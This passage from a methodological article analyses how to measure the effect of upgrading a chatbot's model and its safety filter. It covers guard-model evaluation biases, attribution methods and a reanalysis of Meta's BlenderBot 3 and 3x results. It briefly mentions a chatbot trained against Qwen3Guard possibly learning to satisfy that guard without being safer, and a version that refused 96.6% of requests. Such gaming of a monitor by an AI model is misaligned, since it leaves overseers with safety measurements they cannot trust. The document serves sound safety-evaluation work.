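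A worse filter can also pass this test. Suppose another candidate catches only 100 of the 200 inappropriate drafts, including 40 of the 80 that the old filter missed. On the screened data, the candidate catches 50% of the inappropriate replies and the old filter catches none, but replacing the old filter with the candidate would let 100 inappropriate replies reach users instead of 80.

The old BlenderBot filter scored 51.42 on the users' conversations rather than zero, so the test set probably also contained unsafe messages that it could catch. Many of these may be users' messages, which remain in the log whether or not the filter flags them. Crowdworkers rated 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's. If users' messages made up most of the unsafe class, the new filter's score of 98.44 mainly measures how well it recognises abusive users and is weaker evidence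 that it catches bad drafts. Xu and colleagues do not break the test set down, so the share of the 47-point gain that comes from selection is unknown.

### Labelling a random sample of drafts

An operator can avoid the selection effect by logging each draft before the filter acts on it and having people label a random sample of all drafts, including blocked ones. Both filters then score the same sample. The labelers shouldn't know what either filter decided, since that could influence their judgment. If the operator kept no drafts, it can rerun the model, with the filter off, on a random sample of saved conversations.

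Inappropriate drafts are rare, so labelling a random sample takes a lot of work. In the example, people would have to read 10,000 drafts to find 200 inappropriate ones. But to learn which filter is better on that sample, they need to label only the 540 drafts on which the filters disagree. Among these, the new filter alone catches 50 inappropriate drafts and the old filter alone catches 10, so the new filter catches 40 more. Each filter also wrongly blocks 240 acceptable drafts that the other passes, so they raise the same number of false alarms.

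Estimating the catch rates themselves takes more labels, because somebody has to look for inappropriate drafts that both filters missed. The operator could have people label all 900 drafts that at least one filter blocked and a random fifth of the 9,100 that both passed. That fifth would contain about 6 inappropriate drafts, and multiplying by five gives an estimate of 30 that both filters missed. The estimate is rough. If the sample happened to contain 3 or 9 instead, the new filter's estimated catch rate would be 86% or 74%, when the true figure is 80%, but the net gain of 40 catches would not change.

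### Other users, other months

A random sample of drafts represents the chatbot's traffic only in the period when the operator collected it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues argued that their test set of provoked conversations was the best guide to how well a filter would work in real use, because it came closest to how people would use the chatbot. But a chatbot's users can change within weeks. Before BlenderBot 3's launch, a small advertising campaign brought in users who were much less adversarial and set off the filter less often. After press coverage and social media posts, many conversations turned to divisive politics and to Meta and its chief executive. A filter retrained on drafts from those months learns from many examples of that kind of provocation, but perhaps from few examples of whatever comes next.

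Guard models can be much less accurate on new prompts than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 newly written ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy overall, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. For one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, the drop was only 6.5 points. The new prompts may be harder, but that alone would hardly explain why Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell so much more. Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks, or its training data may have included some of their prompts.

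A gain can also depend on language. In the documentation for Llama Guard 4, Meta reports that the model had a catch rate of 69% on English text, 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and a false-alarm rate of 11%, 3 points lower. On multilingual text, its catch rate was 2 points lower than Llama Guard 3's. The lower score that Wu and colleagues found for Llama Guard 4 on replies came mainly from Chinese, where its F1 was 59.9 and Llama Guard 3's was 69.5. In English the two models were nearly level, at 64.0 for Llama Guard 4 and 64.7 for Llama Guard 3.

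Averages hide similar differences between kinds of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test collection rather than the similarly named guard model, reports an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech in its Instagram material and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. If identity misrepresentation becomes more common, more of it will reach users even though the filter hasn't changed.

The threshold may not carry over either. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes safety classifiers that were applied to data from another source with the threshold kept at 0.5. They still caught most of the unsafe items, but many of the items they flagged were safe.

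More varied training data do not reliably solve the problem. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding new kinds of conversations to the training data of guard models raised the catch rate on some unfamiliar test sets but barely changed or lowered it on others. Karne had more success in retraining Qwen3Guard. The retrained model caught 89% of the harmful requests that the chatbot model would answer, up from 24%, and also improved on benchmarks not used in the retraining. However, it produced more false alarms on harmless text, which Karne could reduce but not eliminate.

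Developers can test for this before release by holding back a whole source of data from training, instead of a random part of every source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains classifiers of malicious prompts on all datasets but one, tests them on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For a chatbot's filter, the developer could hold back data from the most recent month, one language or one group of users.

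Replacing the model behind the filter changes the drafts as well. Karne found that filters for users' requests were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the chatbot model refused as one it answered, so part of their apparent success came from blocking requests that would have done no harm because the model refused them anyway. If a new model refuses different requests, the filter has different requests to catch, and a catch rate measured with the old model may no longer hold.

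## Calculating how an upgrade changes the measured rates

The rate of inappropriate replies that users see depends on how often the model drafts one and how often the filter lets it through. Anyone who knows these two numbers can calculate how much a new filter will lower a published rate, and how much of an improvement comes from the model.

### From the raw rate to the visible rate

If 20 of 1,000 drafts are inappropriate and the filter misses 40% of them, 8 reach users. In general:

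visible rate = raw rate × miss rate

The formula assumes that replacement replies are never inappropriate, so every inappropriate reply a user sees is a draft the filter missed. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) studies a system that continues short stories and filters out sentences in which a character gets hurt. The paper similarly defines a failure as the classifier labeling such a sentence as safe.

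A fixed message that declines to answer will nearly always satisfy the assumption, but a cheerful change of subject may not, for instance if the user has just mentioned a death. To see how much this matters, we need the share of drafts that the filter blocks:

blocked share = raw rate × catch rate + (1 − raw rate) × false-alarm rate

With a raw rate of 2.0%, a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter blocks 6.1% of drafts (1.2% that are inappropriate and 4.9% that are acceptable). If one replacement reply in 50 were inappropriate, replacements would add about 0.12 percentage points to the visible rate of 0.80% from missed drafts. Raising the catch rate to 90% would cut the rate from missed drafts to 0.20%, but replacements would add about 0.13 points.

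Dividing the visible rate by the raw rate gives the miss rate. In the 2020 BlenderBot tests, 45.0% of replies were unsafe with no filter, 21.8% with the older filter and 5.6% with the newer one, which implies miss rates of about 48% and 12%. The chatbot screened users' messages as well as its own replies, so these miss rates are for both checks combined.

### Four combinations of model and filter

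Suppose a developer replaces both the model and the filter. On the same prompts, the old model has a raw rate of 2.0% and the new one 1.0%. The old filter catches 60% of either model's inappropriate drafts and the new filter catches 90%. Both filters have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The visible rates are:

| | Old filter (misses 40%) | New filter (misses 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (raw rate 2.0%) | 0.80% | 0.20% |
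| New model (raw rate 1.0%) | 0.40% | 0.10% |

The new model halves the visible rate behind either filter. The absolute drop is 0.40 percentage points behind the old filter but only 0.10 points behind the new one, because the new filter already blocks most of the replies that the new model avoids writing. Per million replies, users see 4,000 fewer inappropriate replies with the old filter and 1,000 fewer with the new one.

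A developer who compares the old model and filter with the new model and filter will find that the rate of inappropriate responses fell eightfold, from 0.80% to 0.10%. The new model accounts for a factor of two and the new filter for a factor of four. Crediting the model with the whole fall would overstate its improvement fourfold.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured all four combinations for a real system. They trained one language model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after removing the most toxic documents. They ran each model with and without a filter that drew up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first one with a low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. A separate classifier served as the judge. On toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic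 was:

| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary text | 87% | 31% |
| Trained on cleaned text | 63% | 16% |

Cleaning the training text cuts the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by 48% with the filter and by 28% without it. That chance can't exceed 100%, which compresses differences between high failure rates, so cleaning appears to help more when the filter is on. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, cleaning would lower the rate per continuation from about 7.8% to 3.9% without the filter, and from about 1.5% to 0.7% with it. The rate would then roughly halve in both columns, as it does with the new model in the invented example. These rates are rough, because some prompts draw out far more toxic text than others.

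### Ratios and absolute differences

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test two treatments in one trial, giving each patient both, one or neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes two ways to check for an interaction, where the effect of one treatment depends on whether the patient also receives the other.

To measure the interaction on the ratio scale, the researcher multiplies the rate with both changes by the rate with neither, then divides by the product of the other two rates. For the chatbot, this gives (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.40 × 0.20) = 1, which means no interaction. On the absolute scale, the interaction is 0.10 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.80 = 0.30 percentage points, where zero would mean no interaction. The model and filter therefore act independently on the ratio scale but overlap on the absolute scale.

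The overlap consists of inappropriate replies that either change would have prevented on its own. With the old filter, the old model shows users 800 inappropriate replies per 100,000. Replacing only the model prevents 400 of them and replacing only the filter prevents 600, but replacing both prevents 700, which is 300 fewer than the sum. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* expresses such overlaps as a share of the starting rate. In this example, the separate reductions of 50% and 75% combine to 87.5%, which is 37.5 percentage points less than their sum.

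Epidemiologists disagree about which scale to use. *Distributional interaction* calls the choice controversial but finds the case for the absolute scale persuasive for detecting whether two causes reinforce each other. For chatbots, the choice depends on what the developer wants to know.

Ratios are better for describing what a new model contributes. If a filter catches the same share of both models' inappropriate drafts, the ratio of their visible rates equals the ratio of their raw rates. A finding that the new model halves the rate therefore also applies to a company that uses a different filter with this property.

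Absolute differences are better than ratios for deciding whether a change is worth making. If the new model costs more to run, the operator needs to know whether it will prevent 4,000 or 1,000 inappropriate replies per million. A ratio doesn't show this, because halving the rate from 0.002% to 0.001% prevents only 10 per million. Ratios also depend on which outcome is counted. The eightfold fall in inappropriate replies is the same change as a rise in acceptable replies from 99.2% to 99.9%, a relative increase of about 0.7%.

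A better filter also makes the model's absolute effect harder to measure, because detecting a gap of 0.10 points takes many more labelled replies than detecting a gap of 0.40.

### Dividing the credit for a fall

Developers may still want to say how many of the 0.70 percentage points came from the model. The answer depends on which change they count first:

| Order of the changes | Points credited to the model | Points credited to the filter |
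|---|---|---|
| Model first (0.80% → 0.40% → 0.10%) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Filter first (0.80% → 0.20% → 0.10%) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The same difficulty arises wherever a total is the product of several factors. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) discusses it for revenue, which is units sold times average price. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses it for forecasts whose inputs changed between two runs. Analysts often replace the inputs one at a time and record how the forecast changes at each step. These changes always add up exactly to the total change, but each input's share can vary greatly with the order of replacement.

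Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists its advantages, including that the shares still add up to the total and that a component that makes no difference in any combination gets no credit. However, the calculation requires the result for every combination. Two changes require four rates, and if the developer also changed the model's instructions, three changes would require eight.

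*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) also considers a method based on logarithms, which doesn't depend on the order of the changes either. An eightfold fall is three halvings, one from the model and two from the filter. The method therefore attributes a third of the 0.70-point fall, or about 0.23, to the model and 0.47 to the filter. A rate of zero needs special treatment, for example if the new filter misses nothing in the test.

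Replacing the old model lowers the visible rate by 0.40 points with the old filter and by 0.10 points with the new one, so no user would experience a fall of 0.25. Nor is 0.23 the effect of anything the developer could release. If the developer released the new filter in March and the new model in June, the new model lowered the rate users saw by 0.10 points, provided that they made the same kinds of requests throughout.

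### When the filter catches less of the new model's failures

So far each filter has caught the same share of both models' inappropriate drafts. Suppose instead that the new filter catches 90% of the old model's but only 80% of the new model's. The new model's visible rate is then 1.0% × 20% = 0.20%, the same as the old model's. Testing both models behind the new filter would show no difference, although the new model writes half as many inappropriate drafts. If the filter caught only 70% of the new model's inappropriate drafts, its visible rate would be 0.30%, and it would look worse than the old model.

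The catch rate can fall without any change to the filter. Say the old model writes 200 inappropriate drafts in 10,000, of which the filter blocks 180 and misses 20. The developer then trains a new model that avoids 100 of those failures, all of a kind the filter recognises. Of the 100 inappropriate drafts that remain, the filter blocks 80 and misses 20. The filter's catch rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, but users see as many inappropriate replies as before.

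This is more likely if the model and the filter learn from the same labels. If annotators reliably mark crude insults as unsafe but overlook subtle ones, the filter learns to block crude insults and the model learns not to write them. Neither learns much about subtle insults, so these make up a larger share of the new model's failures.

The overlap may be even greater if the filter also labels the chatbot's training data. Xu and colleagues used their retrained filter, together with the classifier that rates replies good or bad, to sort BlenderBot 3's conversations into examples for BlenderBot 3x to imitate and examples for it to avoid. An inappropriate reply that neither classifier recognised could end up among the examples to imitate. Xu and colleagues did not report the filter's catch rate separately for the two models, so it is unknown whether the rate was lower for BlenderBot 3x.

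The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an even closer connection. Its developers trained a small chatbot model by rewarding it for replies that their guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged safe. They did not use Qwen3Guard to evaluate the result, because the chatbot might have learned to satisfy it without becoming equally safe by other standards. For the same reason, Qwen3Guard may be a weak filter for this chatbot. In the version they also trained to be helpful, a separate language model still judged 13.5% of replies to mostly harmful prompts unsafe, and Qwen3Guard might pass many of them.

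The clearest measurements come from simulated driving. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a car and paired it with a separate monitor that braked when it detected an imminent collision. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor to see whether it would have prevented any crash. The crash rate with the monitor equals the rate without it multiplied by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent, which is the same calculation as for a filtered chatbot.

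| | Second version of the network | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

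In the heavier traffic, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second when driving alone, but 18% more often when the monitor was active. The monitor had not changed, but the network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor. If the monitor had still prevented the same share of crashes, the fifth version would have had about 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all four traffic conditions, but the actual rate was 0.174.

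Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their cars crashed far more often than any real product could. Not every improvement weakens the monitor, either. Between the first and second versions, crashes in ordinary traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre, and the monitor prevented 76% of them with both versions. Their monitor followed fixed rules and learned from no labels, so shared training data is not the only possible cause of the effect. It can also occur just because the easy failures disappear first.

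For chatbots, the evidence is less direct. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on ten chatbots' replies to prompts designed to get around their safety training. Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 60.0 on Llama 2's replies to 91.2 on Starling's. The paper suggests that guard models trained on one chatbot's replies may transfer poorly to others. But eight of the nine guard models scored lowest on Llama 2's replies, perhaps only because few of those replies were unsafe, which lowers F1 by itself.

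A developer who has all four visible rates can use the ratio calculation from clinical trials to look for the problem. If the old filter still catches 60% of both models' inappropriate drafts and the new filter catches 90% and 80%, the result is (0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.40 × 0.20) = 2 instead of 1. But a result of 1 doesn't prove that each filter catches the same share of both models' inappropriate drafts, because both filters' miss rates may have risen by the same factor when the model changed.

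### Replacement replies and denominators

A replacement reply that is never inappropriate can still be marked as faulty. Judges often label several faults at once, and they may mark a change of subject as off-topic even when it is a sensible response to abuse. In the running example, the old filter blocks 6.1% of the old model's drafts. If the judge marks half the replacements as off-topic, the filter adds about 3 percentage points of off-topic replies while removing 1.2 points of inappropriate ones, so turning it on could raise the total share of faulty replies.

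An upgrade changes this total too. If the new filter catches 90% of inappropriate drafts and keeps the 5% false-alarm rate, it blocks 6.7% of drafts and adds about 3.4 points of off-topic replies. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would block 2.8% and add 1.4 points. Since most drafts are acceptable, the false-alarm rate largely determines how many replacements users see. A chatbot may therefore appear better at staying on topic when only its filter has improved.

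Models can also learn to write canned messages themselves. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 to answer unsafe conversations with one fixed message. In the most hostile conversations, the share of replies that their filter judged safe rose from 59.8% to 99.4%. But the model also gave the message in safe conversations, and the share of replies that their quality classifier rated good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. Varying the message and training the model not to use it in safe conversations restored the quality score to 90.4% and kept 99.6% of replies safe. A count of filter blocks would not include these messages, because the model wrote them itself.

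Leaving replacement replies out of the denominator gives a different rate:

rate among passed drafts = raw rate × miss rate ÷ (1 − blocked share)

The choice of denominator matters little in the running example, but it matters much more when testers provoke the chatbot and the filter blocks a large share of its drafts. In the 2020 BlenderBot test, the newer filter reduced unsafe replies from 45.0% to 5.6%, so it must have replaced at least 39.4% of replies. Excluding the replaced replies from the denominator raises the 5.6% rate to at least 9.2%.

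The same formula gives the visible rate for a system that asks the model for new drafts until one passes, if every new draft is equally likely to be inappropriate and the filter is equally likely to catch it. With the old model and old filter, this system would show users inappropriate replies 0.85% of the time, compared with 0.80% for a system that uses prepared messages.

The measured rate also depends on whether the denominator includes refusals that the chatbot writes itself. Qwen3Guard's developers trained one version of their chatbot only to satisfy the guard model. It refused 96.6% of requests, and the separate language model judged just 0.3% of its replies unsafe. A second version, also trained to be helpful, refused 5.3%, and 13.5% of its replies were judged unsafe. Over all replies, the helpful version's unsafe rate was 45 times as high. Over only the requests that each version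 answered, the rates were about 9% for the first version and 14% for the helpful one. These two rates are approximate because different classifiers counted the refusals and the unsafe replies, and because 0.3% amounts to only six or seven replies.

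## The BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x comparison

In 2023, Meta's researchers reported that BlenderBot 3x gave fewer inappropriate replies than BlenderBot 3. They had upgraded both the model and the filter, but they ran both models behind the upgraded filter when they compared them in public, so the difference doesn't include the filter's improvement. The result is still hard to interpret, mainly because it is based on a handful of user complaints.

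### How BlenderBot 3x differed from BlenderBot 3

Both chatbots started from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that Meta had trained on general text. For BlenderBot 3, Meta trained it further on conversations and tasks from crowdworkers. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues added the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3 from 5 August to 17 November 2022 to the training data. These 227,637 conversations contained about 2.76 million replies from the chatbot.

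Many of those replies were poor, and users had reacted to fewer than 5% of them. Xu and colleagues therefore relied on two classifiers to label the rest, and trained the model in rounds:

1. The classifier that rates replies good or bad and the retrained safety filter label the chatbot's replies. The researchers discarded uncertain labels, as well as good examples from users who had written unsafe messages.
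2. The model learns to imitate the good replies and to avoid the bad ones. For the bad ones, the researchers used a training method called the Cringe loss. At each word of a bad reply, it picks another word that the model considers likely at that point and trains the model to prefer it.
3. The retrained model writes new replies, the classifiers label those too, and the training repeats.

BlenderBot 3x went through three rounds of training. The bad examples included nonsense and irrelevant replies as well as offensive ones, so the training aimed to improve conversation in general, not just safety. In trials on a 3-billion-parameter version, one round improved the quality of replies but did not improve automatic safety scores overall. Adding examples of safe changes of subject raised those scores, but the full-size model was trained without them.

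### The public test

Xu and colleagues then collected a total of 957 new conversations with the two models on the BlenderBot website, with the retrained filter on both. Visitors could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down.

| Reaction, as a share of all replies | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Thumbs down | 1.63% | 1.40% |
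| – inappropriate | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| – off topic | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| – nonsensical | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| – repetitive | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| – other | 0.29% | 0.26% |

The 0.15% rate for BlenderBot 3 is a concurrent baseline, measured at the same time as the rate for BlenderBot 3x. A historical baseline would be an earlier rate for BlenderBot 3, measured with the filter and users it had then. Since both models ran behind the same filter, the filter upgrade alone can't explain why users flagged BlenderBot 3x half as often as BlenderBot 3.

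Xu and colleagues don't give the dates of the 957 conversations or explain how the website assigned visitors to a model. Random assignment over the same weeks would make the two groups of visitors alike, apart from chance. But if one model ran mostly before the other, a news story or a change in who visited the site could have affected the results.

### How many flags there were

Xu and colleagues published percentages but not the underlying counts, though the percentages limit what the counts can be. For BlenderBot 3, the smallest whole numbers that reproduce all seven percentages include 5 replies flagged as inappropriate out of about 3,440. For BlenderBot 3x, the corresponding figures are 2 out of about 2,710.

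These counts imply about 6.4 replies per conversation, whereas BlenderBot 3 averaged 12.1 in its earlier public use. If the test conversations were about as long as the earlier ones, the true counts would be roughly twice as large, or about 10 flags and 4 flags. Both estimates assume the percentages are shares of all replies in the 957 conversations.

Suppose that users were in fact equally likely to flag either model's replies. BlenderBot 3 wrote about 56% of the replies, so each flag had a 56% chance of falling on it. The probability that it would receive at least 5 of the 7 flags is then:

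21 × 0.56⁵ × 0.44² + 7 × 0.56⁶ × 0.44 + 0.56⁷ ≈ 0.34

Even if the models were equally safe, a gap at least this large in BlenderBot 3x's favour would appear in about a third of such tests. With 10 flags against 4, a gap at least that large would appear in about 19%, so neither result rules out chance.

The smaller counts also leave the true ratio very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for BlenderBot 3's rate of flags per reply runs from a third of BlenderBot 3x's rate to about 20 times that rate. This interval assumes that the flags are independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one visitor flagged several replies in a row.

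If the true rates were 0.15% and 0.07%, a much larger test, with about 27,000 replies from each model, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the earlier average conversation length, that is about 4,500 conversations in total.

The evidence for the increase in thumbs up is stronger. The smallest counts consistent with the reported rates are 73 thumbs up for BlenderBot 3 and 94 for BlenderBot 3x, which had fewer replies. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, unless a few enthusiastic visitors gave many of the ratings.

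### The remark about the original filter

Xu and colleagues noted that the retrained filter improved both models compared with the original release. They added that the difference in inappropriate behaviour would be larger if they compared BlenderBot 3x to the original BlenderBot 3 with its original filter.

If the original filter misses more inappropriate drafts than the retrained one, BlenderBot 3 would show users more inappropriate replies with the original filter. For example, if the original filter missed twice as many, and flags rose in proportion, users would flag 0.30% of BlenderBot 3's replies instead of 0.15%. The gap between BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x would grow from 0.08 to 0.23 percentage points.

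But this was an inference, because Xu and colleagues did not report testing BlenderBot 3 behind the original filter under the same conditions. The retrained filter may well have caught more inappropriate drafts in use, but its scores on conversations the original filter had already screened can't show how many more.

The wider gap would also measure the difference between the whole original system and the whole new one, and the extra 0.15 points in the example would come entirely from the filter. The remark is therefore no reason to think that the public test understated the improvement in the model.

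### BlenderBot 3's earlier record

Meta had published the rate of inappropriate flags for BlenderBot 3 several times before this test, always with the original filter in place.

| When | Filter | Replies | Flagged as inappropriate | Approximate number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch report, August 2022 | Original | 9,197 | 0.16% | 15 |
| Update of 8 August 2022 | Original | 260,000 | 0.11% | 290 |
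| 5 August to 17 November 2022 | Original | 2.76 million | 0.10% | 2,800 |
| Public test alongside BlenderBot 3x | Retrained | 3,440 to 6,880 (estimated) | 0.15% | 5 to 10 (estimated) |

Users flagged BlenderBot 3's responses more often with the retrained safety filter than in most of the earlier data, even though a better filter should lower the rate of inappropriate responses.

Chance could explain this. At a true rate of 0.10%, 3,440 replies would produce between three and four flags on average, and five or more about a quarter of the time. The launch figure is also uncertain, because 15 flags are consistent with a true rate from about 0.09% to 0.27%.

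The share of BlenderBot 3's replies that users marked as nonsensical also changed, from 1.04% between August and November 2022 to 0.38% in the later test. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop, since the earlier rate would have produced 36 such replies in the later test and there were about 13. The model was the same, and a safety filter would not be expected to remove much nonsense. The later results include a separate category for repetition, which the earlier table lacks, but adding those flags raises the later figure only to 0.53%. Different visitors, a different form or different flagging habits could all have contributed, and any of these could also have changed the rate of inappropriate flags.

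The direction of such effects is hard to guess, as the launch figure shows. Meta already had this figure on launch day, so it probably came from the less adversarial visitors whom pre-launch advertising had attracted. Yet it was the highest rate of inappropriate flags recorded for the chatbot.

The denominators may differ too. Shuster and colleagues announced at launch that users had flagged "only 0.16%" of replies, but the announcement did not include the number of replies. Joelle Pineau, then head of fundamental AI research at Meta, reported 70,000 conversations and feedback from 25% of participants "on 260K bot messages" in a note added to the company's blog post a few days later. At the average length of later conversations, 70,000 conversations would contain about 850,000 replies. Either the early conversations were much shorter, or the 260,000 replies came only from conversations with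 people who gave feedback. In the second case, the rate over all replies would be well below 0.11%.

The figures to November contain a smaller discrepancy. 0.10% of 2.76 million replies is about 2,800 flags, but another table in the paper lists only 2,272 replies that users marked inappropriate, or about 0.08%. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The apparent improvement depends heavily on the choice of baseline. BlenderBot 3x's rate of 0.07% is 56% lower than BlenderBot 3's rate at launch, about 30% lower than its rate up to November, and 53% lower than the concurrent baseline. The 56% and 53% figures are close only by coincidence, since the launch rate came from different visitors and a different filter.

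### What a user's flag can show

In the data to November, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs up or down, and only 19% of conversations contained one. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) looked at some of the reasons people don't rate replies in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*. They had 40 people think aloud while using BlenderBot 3's interface, then interviewed them. To rate a reply, people had to stop talking and shift their attention. One participant said they were absorbed in the chat and wouldn't evaluate it until afterwards.

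Behrooz and colleagues therefore suspected that users are less likely to interrupt a more engaging conversation. If so, a more engaging chatbot could receive fewer complaints for the same number of inappropriate replies. Their experiment gives this idea little support. Half the participants saw a simple drawn face beside the chat and found the chatbot more engaging than the others did (3.8 versus 3.2 on a five-point scale). They also reported being more willing to give feedback (4.1 versus 3.6), although with 20 people in each group this difference could be due to chance.

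In the public test, visitors gave a thumbs up or down to 4.87% of BlenderBot 3x's replies and 3.75% of BlenderBot 3's. So BlenderBot 3x's lower rate of inappropriate flags doesn't seem to come from visitors being less willing to rate it. Visitors may still differ in how readily they praise and how readily they complain.

Flags are also an unreliable guide to which replies are inappropriate. As noted earlier, crowdworkers rated 45.8% of the replies with that flag as good. They found the following when they checked replies with other reactions:

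| Users' reaction to the reply | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Other fault | 70.5% |
| Nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Off topic | 38.4% |

An inappropriate flag is some evidence of a bad reply, since crowdworkers found fault with 54% of the flagged replies but only about 18% of the replies that drew no reaction. But users left most inappropriate replies unflagged. Crowdworkers rated 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies inappropriate, which would be about 30,000 of the 2.76 million. They rated about 1,230 of the 2,272 flagged replies bad for any reason, so users flagged at most about 4% of the replies that crowdworkers would have called inappropriate.

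The missing flags can distort a comparison of two rates because users didn't always flag the same share of inappropriate replies. In conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial, crowdworkers rated 2.4% of replies inappropriate, about four times the 0.6% in other conversations. Yet users flagged replies as inappropriate at almost the same rate in both groups, 0.104% and 0.099%. Since the flags didn't show a fourfold difference between two groups of conversations, a twofold difference in flags between two models might have causes other than the models.

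The public test had so few flags that a couple of mistaken ones could also erase the result. If there were 5 flags against 2, and crowdworkers would have found nothing wrong with two of the five flagged replies, the corrected rates would be 0.09% and 0.07%.

### The crowdworkers' test

Xu and colleagues ran a separate test that did not depend on visitors choosing to rate a reply. They randomly sampled 213 earlier conversations whose contexts had been deemed safe, had several models write replies, and had crowdworkers judge every reply. The test included the BlenderBot models and two sizes of Llama, a newer Meta language model, which the researchers had trained on BlenderBot 3's original tasks.

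| Model | Good | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% |
| BlenderBot 3x after one round | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| BlenderBot 3x after two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot 3x after three rounds (final) | 94.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 30B | 72.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama 65B | 75.8% | 0.9% |

The paper mentions no filter in its description of this test. Its statement that both models used the retrained filter refers to the models on the public website. The 1.3% and 0.4% may therefore be rates before filtering. BlenderBot 3's 1.3% is about twice the 0.6% that crowdworkers found in its non-adversarial public conversations, where the original filter was running. Testing without a filter would explain that difference, but so might a different mix of conversations.

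The number of replies is missing here as well. It can't have been 213, because no whole number out of 213 gives 85.3%. About 690 replies from each model would fit the published percentages for BlenderBot 3 and the final BlenderBot 3x, although other numbers would too. With 690 replies each, BlenderBot 3 would have written about 9 inappropriate replies and BlenderBot 3x about 3. If the two models were equally likely to write an inappropriate reply, BlenderBot 3 would still write at least 9 of the 12 about 7% of the time.

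This is stronger evidence than the public test provides, but it isn't conclusive. The Llama models are another reason for caution. They had fewer inappropriate replies than BlenderBot 3 without training on the public's conversations, but far fewer of their replies were good. A model that converses poorly can still avoid inappropriate replies in easy conversations, or the rates may be too noisy to rank the models.

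The gain in good replies is much clearer, because an increase from 85.3% to 94.4% on several hundred replies is far too large to be chance. Xu and colleagues picked the third round because it did best on this test, which tends to inflate the winning score a little, but the visitors' thumbs up also indicate an improvement.

### The model, the filter and the whole system

The two models and two filters can be combined into four systems. User flags are available for three of them, and only the two with the retrained filter were in the same test.

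| | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 0.10% to 0.16% (earlier periods) | 0.15% |
| BlenderBot 3x | not reported | 0.07% |

The right-hand column is the evidence about the model. That column and the crowdworkers' test use different methods and both favour BlenderBot 3x, so it more likely than not writes fewer inappropriate replies in ordinary conversation. Neither result is strong enough to show that the new model halved the rate.

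The evidence for difficult conversations is weaker. On their project page, Xu and colleagues claim that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses "in challenging situations". But their crowdworkers saw only replies to safe contexts, and the results from the website don't separate hostile conversations from friendly ones. The tests on adversarial conversations used the 3-billion-parameter versions, and the versions that did well had been trained on replies that changed the subject.

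The public test provides no evidence about the filter, because both models used the same one. The figures in the top row of the table come from different visitors and periods, so they don't establish that the upgrade achieved little or did harm. Measuring the upgrade's effect would require testing both filters on the same sample of BlenderBot 3's drafts.

Outside researchers could do part of this work. Meta released the conversations, the users' feedback and the crowdworkers' labels, and version 1.7.0 of ParlAI, Meta's software for dialogue research, includes BlenderBot 3. However, the project page lists no download of BlenderBot 3x, and ParlAI has been read-only since November 2023.

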